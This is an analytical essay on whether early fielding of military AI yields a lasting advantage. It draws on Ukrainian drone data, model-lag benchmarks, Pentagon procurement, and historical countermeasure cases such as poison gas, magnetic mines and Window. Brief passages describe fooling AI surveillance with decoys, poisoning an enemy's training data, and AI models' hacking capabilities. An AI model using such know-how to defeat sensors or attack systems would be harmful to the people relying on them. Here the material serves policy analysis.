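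Old data keeps some value because a model can learn general features from it, such as what edges, shadows and vehicles look like from above. But a rival's model can learn those from public images. *Label-Efficient School Detection from Aerial Imagery via Weakly Supervised Pretraining and Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training a model first on automatically labelled images and then on a small hand-labelled set. The first stage helped most when there were only 50 to 100 hand-labelled images, and added little once there were 443. A latecomer can therefore use automatic labels to make up for some of the hand-labelled images it lacks, although this may work less well for missile launchers, which militaries try to hide, than for schools.

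### The state of American military data

The United States has a lot of military data but has had trouble using it. Steckler quotes the manager of Project Linchpin, the army's effort to supply its programmes with trustworthy AI, who said in 2024 that the army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. An official on the surface navy's AI task force said the navy captures only a minuscule percentage of the data its warships produce. The Defense Innovation Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, found that work on data was siloed, that access was still the central obstacle, and that earlier orders to share data had been hard to carry out.

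Some of this evidence is two years old, and Hegseth's January memo was meant to fix the access problem by setting a seven-day limit for justifying a refusal to share data. But an order to share data does not get it labeled or recover what ships never recorded.

*Messier than Oil* (2020), a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that comparing countries by how much raw data they have is misleading, because the advantage goes to whoever first has the data for a particular use stored, cleaned, labelled and ready for training. By that standard, Hegseth's claim that no other military can replicate American operational data is partly irrelevant. A rival with far less data could be ahead in recognizing ships if it had labelled its pictures of ships first.

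### What Ukraine collects and shares

Ukraine has done much more of this preparation. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones were in the air in March 2026, collecting terabytes of footage a day. In August, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that Avengers Labs, the main training archive, held 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, infantry, drones and other targets.

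Five million frames would make about 46 hours of continuous video at 30 frames a second. By the end of 2024, Dmitriev's separate OCHI system had collected 2 million hours from more than 15,000 drone crews, according to The Japan Times (2024). The comparison gives an idea of how much work it takes to turn raw video into training data, although frames chosen from tens of thousands of flights are far more useful for training than 46 hours of ordinary footage. A Ukrainian developer who uses the name Walrus told Euromaidan Press that cleaning and labelling are among the slowest and most expensive parts of the job, and that label quality matters far more than model quality. Merlin Hipp, whose German company trained its AI on millions of videos, thinks quantity also matters a good deal.

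Ukraine's published figures do not yet show that more data is steadily improving its models. Its fixed-wing drones were producing over 50,000 video streams a month in 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly*, and its detection system was processing more than 100,000 by August 2026. Yet the ministry said in 2026 that the system found 70% of enemy targets, and Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* had already reported 70% accuracy in 2025. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because Digital State, a Ukrainian government website, applied the 2025 figure to vehicles and equipment, whereas the 2026 figure covers all targets, including infantry, who are harder to see. The Russians have probably also become better at hiding, in which case Ukraine may need a constant supply of new data just to stay at 70%.

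Ukraine has begun opening the archive to other countries, and in August Britain became the first foreign partner, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that up to a dozen British firms will train models inside a secure system but cannot download the underlying data. Ukraine removes identifying details and delays the release of footage to protect its soldiers. Access is free, but firms must license the resulting software to the Ukrainian army, according to a New York Times report relayed in Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*. About 30 Ukrainian companies already use the archive, and Kyiv is negotiating with other countries.

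More than 100 Ukrainian companies use a second platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Ukraine set it up with Palantir, on terms that neither has published. International Business Times UK's *Palantir News* reports that some Ukrainian soldiers and arms makers want to know what their country gets in return. Palantir replied that customers own and control their data.

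American users have another source of drone footage. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) describes a labelled collection that Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company, offers to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. The company did not disclose where it got the footage.

Ukraine's data sharing helps its partners, but it weakens the argument for fielding immature technology first. British firms will be able to train models on data from a drone war that Britain has not fought. The United States can benefit in the same way, though Ukraine owns much of the most useful data and can change the terms of access.

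### China without a recent war

China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so the PLA has no modern recordings of its own units under fire and no experience of how its equipment holds up against an enemy trying to break it. It does have several partial substitutes.

China's government can draw on an enormous amount of civilian data, but CSET judged in 2020 that this was unlikely to give it an advantage in operations, because militaries need data specific to the environment they operate in and commercial models transferred poorly to military tasks. The point about transfer now looks too strong for some uses, since the Pentagon relies on general-purpose commercial models for office work and to help run Maven. But these models give China little edge, because the United States has them too.

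Exercises are probably worth more. The PLA operates around Taiwan all the time and can record the waters, weather and many of the foreign ships it would meet in a war there. In its own drills it also knows what every target is, so labelling the data is easy. It also seems to be experimenting quickly. Georgetown researchers who reviewed thousands of PLA procurement documents found many projects with short timelines and described "fast-paced and relatively inexpensive experimentation", according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. A former vice chief of the US Navy thinks China is "way ahead of us" in using good data for military purposes, according to USNI News' *Former VCNO* (2024). This is one officer's opinion, and procurement documents show what the PLA wants to buy rather than how well the purchases work.

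Simulation can supply unlimited, perfectly labeled images, such as images of a destroyer from every angle and in every light. It helps much less with unexpected enemy behavior, because a simulated enemy does only what its designers thought of.

Russia could provide some of the missing experience, including records of how Western weapons behave under jamming. But analysts interviewed by Euromaidan Press think Russia is behind Ukraine in organizing its data. Russia has only a patchwork of systems, and it could not save much of its drone footage because it relied on Western servers. Euromaidan Press speculates that China might offer storage in return for data or money, but gives no evidence of such a deal.

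China's lack of combat data is therefore a real weakness, though it probably matters little for recognizing an American destroyer. It matters more for predicting how crews and networks will cope under missile attack.

### Where a lead could grow

A growing lead is most plausible when a force repeats a task many times a day, can see immediately whether it worked, and will soon face the same enemy again. Guiding a drone in the last seconds of an attack meets these conditions well. As Grossman and Goldman explain, the model compares each new video frame with the part of the image the pilot marked and steers towards the best match. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that AI helps most with specific functions such as recognizing targets, tracking them and navigating the final approach. But a rival can copy the basic method,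 which has existed in expensive weapons since the 1970s, so a lead would have to come from handling smoke, decoys and bad weather better than the rival.

Jamming fits too, because a drone crew knows within seconds that it has lost its signal and can record the interference. Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian defence companies, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine has far more up-to-date information on electronic warfare than anyone in the West realizes. But both sides keep changing their equipment, so last year's recordings lose much of their value, and a force that stops collecting will probably lose its lead fairly soon. A rival that starts late doesn't need to match the leader's whole archive, because the older recordings are less useful.

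Data is much less likely to build a lead in choosing bombing targets, because many errors never come to light, or in deciding how to fight a large war, because such wars are rare and each is different. Grossman and Goldman call the shortage of good data in warfighting "a fundamental limitation". The United States has not fought a large fleet battle since the Second World War and the PLA never has, so neither has recordings of one to train on.

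## How quickly AI models go out of date

A force can keep its own recordings for as long as it likes, but its most capable AI models come from companies, and another company usually releases a better one within weeks. Hegseth's order to have the latest models in use within 30 days is an attempt to keep up. Whether the order gives the United States an advantage over China depends on how far ahead American models are and how long each side's armed forces take to start using a model.

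### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release on 14 March 2023. By June 2026, another 17 models had led it for a median of about seven weeks, and none had led for 100 days.

Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference could be chance, so some leads probably lasted longer than its count shows. The best model also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Jaeho Lee*, a list of one researcher's findings, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable was ahead in software engineering. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Astra's two-point lead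 equals about seven weeks of progress.

### How far behind China is

Those leads were between American companies. The lag of open-weight models is a better guide for a contest with China, since the best of them are mostly Chinese and any military can download them.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by four months on average. For each day since January, it matched the best open-weight model with the most recent leading model that was not significantly better. When it required the open-weight model to have a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Four months is therefore near the low end of what the data support.

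*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months. The institute's simulated networks have no active defenders, and it warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking. It also doesn't assume that open-weight models will soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed American models that had made unusually large jumps in April.

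Later tests suggest that caution was sensible. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

The most recent estimates disagree. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, forecasts that China's general lag behind American models, now three to six months, will grow to as much as nine. It attributes this to new barriers to Chinese companies renting advanced chips in other Asian countries, imposed by the United States, and to American companies making distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one) harder. The House Homeland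 Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, although several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation.

The engineer Sebastian Raschka found a shorter lag, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary. On release, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a model only 64 days older, and most open-weight models arrive two to six months behind. His results differ partly because he uses an old, fixed version of an index to keep scores comparable over time, while Tom's Hardware uses a recent version with added tests on which Chinese models do worse. He also measures the lag on the day of release, when it is smallest. Nine months is a forecast, so about four to seven months seems a fair estimate for 2026.

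All these figures could be wrong in either direction. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside services that may degrade them. Both countries also have models the public never sees. None of these measures covers how well a model helps a headquarters while the enemy is jamming its radios.

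The comparisons also mostly concern models that run in large data centres. A vehicle that has lost its link to headquarters needs a model small enough to run on board, and among small models the American lead seems to disappear. Tom's Hardware gives the same score to a new American model, Inkling 2 Mini, and a Chinese one, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, which had been available for several months longer.

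### How long a military takes

GPT-4 held the lead on Epoch's index longer than any other model, but it lost that lead before it reached the most secret American networks. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Microsoft put GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for top-secret intelligence work in early May, almost 14 months after its release, and the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit the system. This was an early case, and much of the delay came from building the isolated cloud, which later models can use.

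Other American examples are faster. Project Maven took eight months from launch to first use in the field, although the first revisions after that took only days. The 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System in 90-day cycles, and at the recent pace the top model on Epoch's index would change nearly twice in one cycle. Changing a system that already works takes much less time than building the first version. But The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argues that a lead of a few months matters little militarily because armed forces need years to absorb AI.

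That argument leaves out the time that China also needs. If *L* is the rival's lag in models, *R* is the time the rival takes to field a model and *F* is the time one's own force takes, then

*Useful lead = L + R − F*

The table assumes the rival takes three months, an invented figure. The times for the American force come from the examples above and from Hegseth's deadline, but only the Maven figure covers the full time until use in the field.

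| Time to field a model | Lead if *L* is 4 months | Lead if *L* is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month (Hegseth's deadline) | 6 months | 9 months |
| 3 months (one corps cycle) | 4 months | 7 months |
| 8 months (Maven's start) | None | 2 months |
| 14 months (GPT-4 on the secret cloud) | None | None |

Fielding a model a month sooner is worth as much as a month's lead in the laboratory. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that a three-month lead in models can disappear quickly if the other side is better at putting models to use.

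### What the 30-day rule gains and costs

The table supports Hegseth's argument. A force that takes 14 months to install a model will always be using one that its rival can match or beat, and a deadline is one way to prevent that.

New AI models appear so often that delays in delivery or testing can use up much of the time before a model is outdated. If a unit gets a new model 30 days after release, it has on average about three weeks before a better one appears somewhere. If testers can check six outputs a day, they need 50 days to complete the roughly 300 faultless trials that would rule out a 1% error rate. By then the next model is due, and the trials have to start again.

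Users also have to relearn when the software fails each time it is updated. Suppose the army's drone-spotting software misses 10 drones in 100, mostly in sleet. The soldiers know this, so they watch the sky themselves when it sleets and spot 8 of the 10. A new version misses only 6 in 100, but mostly at dusk, when nobody expects it to fail, and the soldiers spot just 1 of those. Five drones now get through instead of two, even though the software has improved. The soldiers will learn to watch at dusk if they have enough time before the next version arrives.

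This example is invented, but real models differ a lot in how they fail. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models made up answers to 27% to 85% of short factual questions. Those models are now old, but the spread shows why experience with one model is a poor guide to another. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that rushing evaluation to meet the deadline defeats its purpose, because operators will avoid a model whose failures nobody has studied.

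The department could reduce the problem by updating models at different speeds for different uses. Staff who draft memos can switch to a new model within days, since they can usually correct its mistakes. A targeting system could keep using a version that testers know well while they run its successor on the same cases. Hegseth's order doesn't obviously forbid this, but it makes speed a primary criterion for buying models, which gives officials little reason to do it.

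### The dispute with Anthropic

A military may also have to replace a model that still works well because it disagrees with the supplier about how the model can be used. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks and had a $200 million Pentagon contract from July 2025, according to The Cipher Brief. Anthropic barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and talks broke down when Anthropic refused to waive the restrictions.

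On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. Anthropic sued in March. The bombing of Iran had started the day after Trump's order. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, which ran the American campaign, used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to help choose targets.

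The Pentagon widened its list of suppliers from one to eight on 1 May, about nine weeks after Trump's order. Before it can use a new supplier's model, engineers still have to connect the model to a system such as Maven, rewrite the instructions written for Claude and test the result. Contractors who had built products around Claude faced the same work, for reasons unrelated to how well Claude performed.

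Six months was a political deadline, and the lawsuit makes the case a poor test of how long replacement takes. But if six months is roughly right, replacing one supplier takes about as long as China needs to catch up with an American model.

Both sides can find support in the episode. The Pentagon had become dependent on a company that could refuse certain uses, which is a weakness in a war. But Leah Siskind, a researcher at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, called the treatment of Anthropic a strategic gift to Beijing. Having eight suppliers makes the department less dependent on any one but gives its testers much more to do. If each supplier released a new model every three months, the testers would have 32 a year to check.

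### What survives a change of model

The model's parameters lose their value first. Prompts, the written instructions that engineers refine for a particular model, often need rewriting for the next one. Engineers also have to redo any special tuning, although they can reuse the labelled examples they used for it.

The equipment and people around a model last longer than the model itself. Maven had its map, sensor feeds and chain of approval before anyone added Claude, and a well-designed interface lets engineers replace the model without rebuilding the rest. A library of practice targets with known answers can be used to test every new model. Staff who have learned to check one model's answers still have to learn the next one's weaknesses, but they already know how to look for them. By this reasoning, the 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's testing office reduced a testing capacity that would have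 lasted much longer than any model.

Computing capacity may be the most durable American advantage. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian considers the shortage of advanced chips and memory the main limit on China's progress and argues that the country's plentiful electricity cannot make up for it. But companies own most of the American chips, so the armed forces benefit only as far as those companies will sell to them.

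### A lead that keeps renewing itself

Any one model soon loses its lead, but American companies keep producing new ones. If both militaries take equally long to field a model and China stays six months behind, American units' models will always be six months ahead of Chinese units'. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, made this kind of argument when he said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts".

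The argument is sound but incomplete, because the value of a six-month lead depends on the task. The lead probably matters little for summarizing reports once both sides' models do the job well. A lower price can also offset lower quality. On hacking tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task at advertised prices, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model released five months later, cost $0.28. At those prices, the side that is behind could make about 45 times as many attempts for the same money.

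A lead of a few months matters most when its effects outlast it, and hacking is the clearest example. A force that uses its better model to find and fix flaws in its own software keeps those fixes after the rival catches up. One that breaks into an enemy network may keep its access for years. But Chinese models are already good enough for some attacks. Epoch found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

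## What the enemy learns when a new weapon appears

Secret access to an enemy's network lasts only until the enemy finds the flaw and fixes it. Most weapons, such as tanks, still work after the enemy learns about them. But any new weapon gives the enemy something to study, so in the useful-lead calculation the time to a countermeasure often runs from the weapon's first appearance. A state can show a new weapon early, in the hope of preventing a war, or hide it so that it works better if war comes.

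### When to hide a weapon and when to show it

The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long study "clandestine capabilities" in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020). These depend on a weakness in the rival's defences, so they may become useless once the rival learns of it. A state that keeps such a capability secret cannot deter anyone with it. If the state announces the capability without proof, the rival may not believe the claim, but giving proof lets the rival fix the weakness.

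In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast, Long explains the two conditions that he and Green consider most important. One is how unique the capability is, meaning whether the state has other ways to do the same job. The other is how easily the rival can respond once it knows about the capability.

| | Rival can respond easily | Rival will respond slowly |
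|---|---|---|
| State has no substitute | Hide it | Could go either way |
| State has substitutes | Could go either way | Show it |

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives an example of each extreme. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s, CANOPY WING, to disrupt Soviet command of nuclear forces. The Americans kept quiet about it, apparently because the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about how its air force had shot down a Korean airliner. The Americans had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist a burdensome change to their procedures.

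A country may also come to reveal a capability it once concealed. In the 1960s the United States was good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret because few other sources could give as much warning of a major war, and because it expected the Soviets to find a countermeasure if they learned of it. A spy ring in the US Navy then gave the secret away. The Soviets developed longer-range missiles so that their submarines could stay close to home, and the Americans needed years to recover part of what they had lost. By the 1980s the Americans believed that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines whatever they knew about American tracking, and US admirals discussed it in public testimony to Congress. Long thinks this was fairly effective in discouraging the Soviets from competing.

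Long and Green expect that showing a capability is most useful in long peacetime competition. In a crisis, a rival may back down, fix its weaknesses and return two years later. In a major war, a state will simply use what it has.

In a review of the article, Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests doing some of both by revealing what a weapon can do while hiding the technical details. The United States seems to have done this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that stealth worked but fed them false information about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a working Soviet countermeasure. Holmes also warns that a very secret weapon may disappoint in war because nobody has practised with it under realistic conditions. Fielding a weapon in secret can partly solve this problem. The F-117 stealth aircraft was in service for about five years before the Pentagon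 admitted in 1988 that it existed, and its crews trained at night in the Nevada desert.

Green and Long's framework is sensible, but most of their evidence comes from secrets that leaked or that officials chose to release, so the best-kept secrets are missing from their sample.

### Poison gas in 1915 and 1917

On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along about 6 km of front, and the wind carried the gas over soldiers who had no masks. Many panicked, and the Germans took more than 1,800 prisoners and 51 guns. Two days later, Canadian troops with improvised protection held most of their line against a second cloud. British troops had simple cotton pads by early May, and in June the army issued 2.5 million chemically treated flannel hoods, which worked much better. Germany had therefore largely lost its advantage from chlorine within about two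 months.

The Germans had enough gas to open a gap but not enough troops to exploit it. General Erich von Falkenhayn, who commanded the German army, saw the attack mainly as a distraction from troop movements to the east. According to EBSCO, the attack also waited so long for the right wind that the reserves meant for it had already gone to Russia. Although the British had known about the preparations for several days, secrecy was not the problem, because they assumed the attack would fail.

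The British copied the weapon in five months and released chlorine at Loos that September. The wind was poor, and their own gas caused more than 2,600 British casualties in three days, though only seven men died. Before Ypres, a German commander had worried that the Allies would gain more from gas in the long run because the prevailing wind there blows from the west.

Germany waited until it had a huge stock of mustard gas before first using it in July 1917, then fired more than a million shells in the first ten days. British forces suffered 14,276 gas casualties in three weeks, more than in all the earlier gas attacks on them. France had no mustard-gas shells of its own until March 1918, and Britain had none until September. The large stock helped, but mustard gas was also harder to counter because it burned skin that a mask didn't cover, and Germany's chemical industry was much larger than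 its enemies'. 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* judges that Germany stayed ahead in developing new gases throughout the war. Germany did this by replacing each gas as masks improved, but it still lost the war.

### The magnetic mine

A magnetic mine lies on the seabed and explodes when it senses the magnetic field of a steel ship passing overhead. Germany began laying mines off Britain on 3 September 1939, according to *Minesweeping in the Second World War* (Stanley, 2020). The British realized a month later that some were magnetic, when mines hit two ships off Swansea in a channel that minesweepers had cleared many times. By late November the British could barely keep the port of London open.

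Then, on 22 or 23 November (accounts differ), a German aircraft happened to drop mines onto mudflats at Shoeburyness, near the mouth of the Thames, where low tide exposed them. A naval team under Lieutenant Commander John Ouvry disarmed them, and the Australian War Memorial records that the magnetic fuse from one reached a government physicist intact. Once scientists knew how the fuse worked, they could protect ships by degaussing, running an electric current through a cable round the hull so that the cable's magnetic field cancels most of the ship's own. The navy also began testing a towed electric cable on minesweepers in January 1940, and in March it decided to fit the cable to every sweeper that could use it. By the end of April, mines of all kinds had sunk 133 ships in British waters.

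Weapons and Warfare dates effective countermeasures to mid-1940, roughly nine months after Germany began laying mines. The British could work quickly after the find at Shoeburyness because they had been studying ships' magnetism since the mid-1930s, as The Engineer's *November 1945* explains. They could have been quicker still, since Britain had used magnetic mines itself in 1918. *The Sea Approaches and Coastal Waters*, a chapter of the official naval history, quotes a British report of 1919 that urged steady experiments on ways to destroy such mines, but twenty years later the navy had cut the funding for a ship that could destroy them.

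According to Weapons and Warfare, Germany had few magnetic mines at the start of the war, and its naval commander wasted the surprise by laying them in small numbers. Other sources put the stock as high as 22,000, perhaps at a later date, and blame the air force for not releasing enough aircraft to lay them. Either way, Germany did not lay enough at once to close the main British ports before the British understood how the mines worked. A concentrated attack in the spring of 1940 might have closed the ports for a few weeks, though by then another accident could have revealed the secret.

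Germany kept the mine useful by changing its fuse. In May 1940 it introduced mines that responded to the opposite magnetic polarity, so sweepers had to cover the same water twice. In August some mines turned out to arm after a delay or to let several ships pass before exploding. In October Germany introduced a mine triggered by sound. The British recovered one that month near Porthcawl in Wales, and before the end of the year they were widely fitting sweepers with a vibrating hammer that set such mines off.

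### Window and the cost of waiting

Britain held back Window, a radar countermeasure, for more than a year. Window consisted of paper strips coated with aluminium foil, and a cloud of them reflected radar waves and filled a radar screen with false echoes. Bomber Command was ready to use it in the spring of 1942, but British tests showed that it would also jam the radar of Britain's night fighters. Officials feared that Germany would copy it at once and use it when bombing British cities.

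German scientists had already discovered the same trick, and both sides were keeping it secret from each other. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, restricted work on it because he was afraid that the British would learn of it. His restrictions also slowed German research into a remedy, which left Germany less ready for Window when the British used it.

The British first used Window over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. Of 791 bombers, 12 (1.5%) failed to return, compared with about 6% on earlier raids on the city. Within weeks, the Germans stopped directing each fighter from its own ground radar and instead sent large numbers of fighters towards the stream of bombers or the burning target. On 23 August, 56 of 727 bombers (7.7%) failed to return from Berlin. Berlin was a longer and more dangerous flight than Hamburg, so comparing the two raids exaggerates how quickly the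 benefit disappeared. By early 1944, many German night fighters also had a new radar on a wavelength that the original Window strips did not affect.

Bomber Command lost roughly 2,000 aircraft in the 14 months or so that Window was held back. If Window had prevented a quarter of those losses, it would have saved 500 bombers and around 3,000 men. The delay probably caused fewer losses than that, because the Germans would have started to adapt in 1942 and Window would have given its best protection for a few months of that year, when Bomber Command was smaller.

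Britain's fear of imitation made delay reasonable in 1942, when German bombers were still attacking its cities. By the summer of 1943 most of those bombers were deployed elsewhere, and Britain was about to receive a night-fighter radar that coped better with foil. Germany dropped its own version over England from October 1943, but too few bombers came for it to matter much. The delay probably lasted too long, because the danger had faded well before July 1943.

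### Excalibur in Ukraine

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself by satellite signals. American troops first fired it in combat in 2007, and for 15 years they used it against enemies who had little ability to jam it. In Ukraine, crews hit their targets more than 50% of the time in early 2023 but less than 10% within months, according to a confidential Ukrainian assessment reported in TurDef's *U.S. Weapons Lose Effectiveness Against Russian Jamming*. The Japan Times (2024) reports that the Ukrainian military stopped using the shells.

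Jamming was probably the main cause of the misses, because other satellite-guided weapons also became less accurate and crews should have been getting better with practice. Kyiv Post points out that crews who skipped preparation steps to save time may have caused some of the misses.

Ukraine never had Excalibur in decisive numbers. By late 2023 the United States had promised Ukraine more than 7,000 guided 155mm shells and more than two million ordinary ones, or about one guided shell for every 300 ordinary ones. A larger first delivery could have destroyed more Russian guns before jamming made the shells less accurate. However, Excalibur was a mature weapon, and Russia already had the jammers. Moving and adjusting them took far less time than inventing them would have.

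### How long the countermeasures took

The dates below are rough, especially for the last column, because no countermeasure was perfect.

| Weapon | First use against this enemy | Time to a fairly effective countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | April 1915 | 2 months |
| Mustard gas | July 1917 | None before the war ended |
| Magnetic mine | September 1939 | About 9 months |
| Acoustic mine | October 1940 | Under 3 months |
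| Window | July 1943 | 1 month for new tactics, about 6 for new radar |
| Excalibur | By early 2023 | Several months |

Defenders responded fastest when they already had most of what they needed. The British had learned to recover mines before the acoustic version arrived, and Russia already had jammers. Attackers usually revealed a weapon before they could exploit the surprise, as with the tanks on the Somme. Of the two gases, the one Germany stockpiled before using did far more damage in its first weeks. These are all wartime cases, though, and a rival at peace may respond much more slowly.

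### What an AI system reveals

An enemy can learn about a fielded AI system without seeing any of its code. If the army puts its drone-spotting software in every platoon, the enemy can see where the cameras are and which way they point. Each attack also tests the system, and after enough attacks the enemy will know in what weather and at what times its drones tend to get through, perhaps before the army does. The enemy may also capture a device and test it at leisure.

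Finding a weakness may take very little effort. Steckler recalls that US Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. This was a small test of an early system, and newer models would probably do better.

Russian and Ukrainian troops already use inflatable and plywood decoys, fake bunkers, smoke, and cloaks that hide body heat. They developed most of these to fool human observers, but the same tricks can fool software. If an army records a strike on a plywood launcher as a real hit, the error can also spoil the training data for later versions of the software.

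Steckler cites reports that China's PLA is training soldiers for "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data, exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms and attacking the infrastructure that holds the data. The reports show what the PLA wants to be able to do, but give little evidence of how well it would work against American systems. They also suggest that China will not wait to see every American system in the field before it starts on countermeasures. If so, holding a system back would delay China's response less than if the PLA were not already preparing.

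Holding a system back also hides less when it uses a commercial model. A rival can often get the same model and study its errors in private, though not the sensors, data and rules the military has added.

### Invisible software and visible deterrence

Much military AI reveals very little to an enemy, even when it is fielded early. If software helps a headquarters predict which lorries will break down, the enemy may notice that supplies arrive more reliably, but it will not easily learn why. The risk of exposure is much greater for systems the enemy encounters directly, such as drones, cameras and jammers.

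Visible deployment may also deter rivals. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* uses the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft as cases of the United States revealing weapons for strategic effect. Software is harder to use for this. A rival can photograph a bomber or count ships, but it cannot see from outside whether an AI system works, so it may dismiss an American announcement as a bluff. A convincing demonstration would have to show the system doing something difficult, and the rival would learn more about how to counter it. Showing off a system that is still unreliable might even encourage a rival to think it could win.

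### When the enemy adapts faster than the update

The best reply is that the army can send out new software in days, whereas Germany had to fit its night fighters with a new radar. Software can also help a weapon get past a defence. When Ukraine began to intercept fewer Russian Iskander missiles, several reports pointed to new software that let the missiles manoeuvre better near the target. RUSI's *Iskander* treats this as one of several possible explanations.

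Suppose the enemy needs *A* weeks to find a way round each version of the drone-spotting software. The army then needs *U* weeks to notice the problem, correct it, retest the software and install the new version. The share of the time for which the software works as intended is

*A / (A + U)*

If the enemy takes six weeks to adapt to the software and the army takes two weeks to update it, the software works 75% of the time. If the update takes 18 weeks, the software works only 25% of the time. The enemy's adaptation outruns the update when the army's update time (*U*) is longer than the enemy's adaptation time (*A*), because the software then fails more than half the time. Real contests are more complicated, since the enemy can look for its next trick while the army is still fixing the last one, and a trick usually makes a system less effective rather than useless.

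Fast programmers can shorten only part of *U*, because the army may take months to notice that a decoy has fooled it. Retraining also cannot recover information that the sensor never captured. If smoke hides a drone from the camera completely, the army needs a different sensor, so it can adapt only as fast as it can field new hardware. Until that sensor arrives, sending the software to more platoons protects them in clear weather but also gives the enemy more chances to practise against it.

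## Early designs that persist and operators who stop trusting them

A poor first version of a technology can keep doing harm after a better one is available. If smoke blinds the cameras the army has given every platoon, the army may keep them because replacing them all would be expensive. Soldiers who have watched the software miss drones may go on ignoring it after engineers have fixed it. Economists call the persistence of an early design lock-in, and psychologists have studied why people stop trusting a machine.

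### How users settle on a worse design

The economist Brian Arthur traced lock-in to increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Users find its faults, makers improve it, and other companies build equipment to fit it. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways. A railway benefits more from a track gauge (the distance between the rails) when more of its connecting lines use the same gauge.

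In this invented example, an army's units can choose between two designs for spotting drones. Design A is worth 10 points to its first user and improves by one point each time another unit adopts it. Design B is rougher and starts at 7 points, but would improve by two points each time.

| Units already using the design | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 13 | 13 |
| 10 | 20 | 27 |

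The first unit picks A. When the second unit chooses, A has 11 points and B still has 7, because nobody has used B. The gap grows with each choice, so every unit picks A, although B would have been better from the fifth unit on if the earlier units had picked it.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, shows that chance can also decide the winner. Suppose half the users value design A at 10 and B at 7, the other half value A at 7 and B at 10, and each adoption adds one point to a design's value. Once A is four users ahead, even users who initially preferred B choose A, so its lead becomes permanent. If users arrive in random order, one design gains a four-user lead after 16 choices on average. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that lock-in can get worse when people try to predict what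 others will choose.

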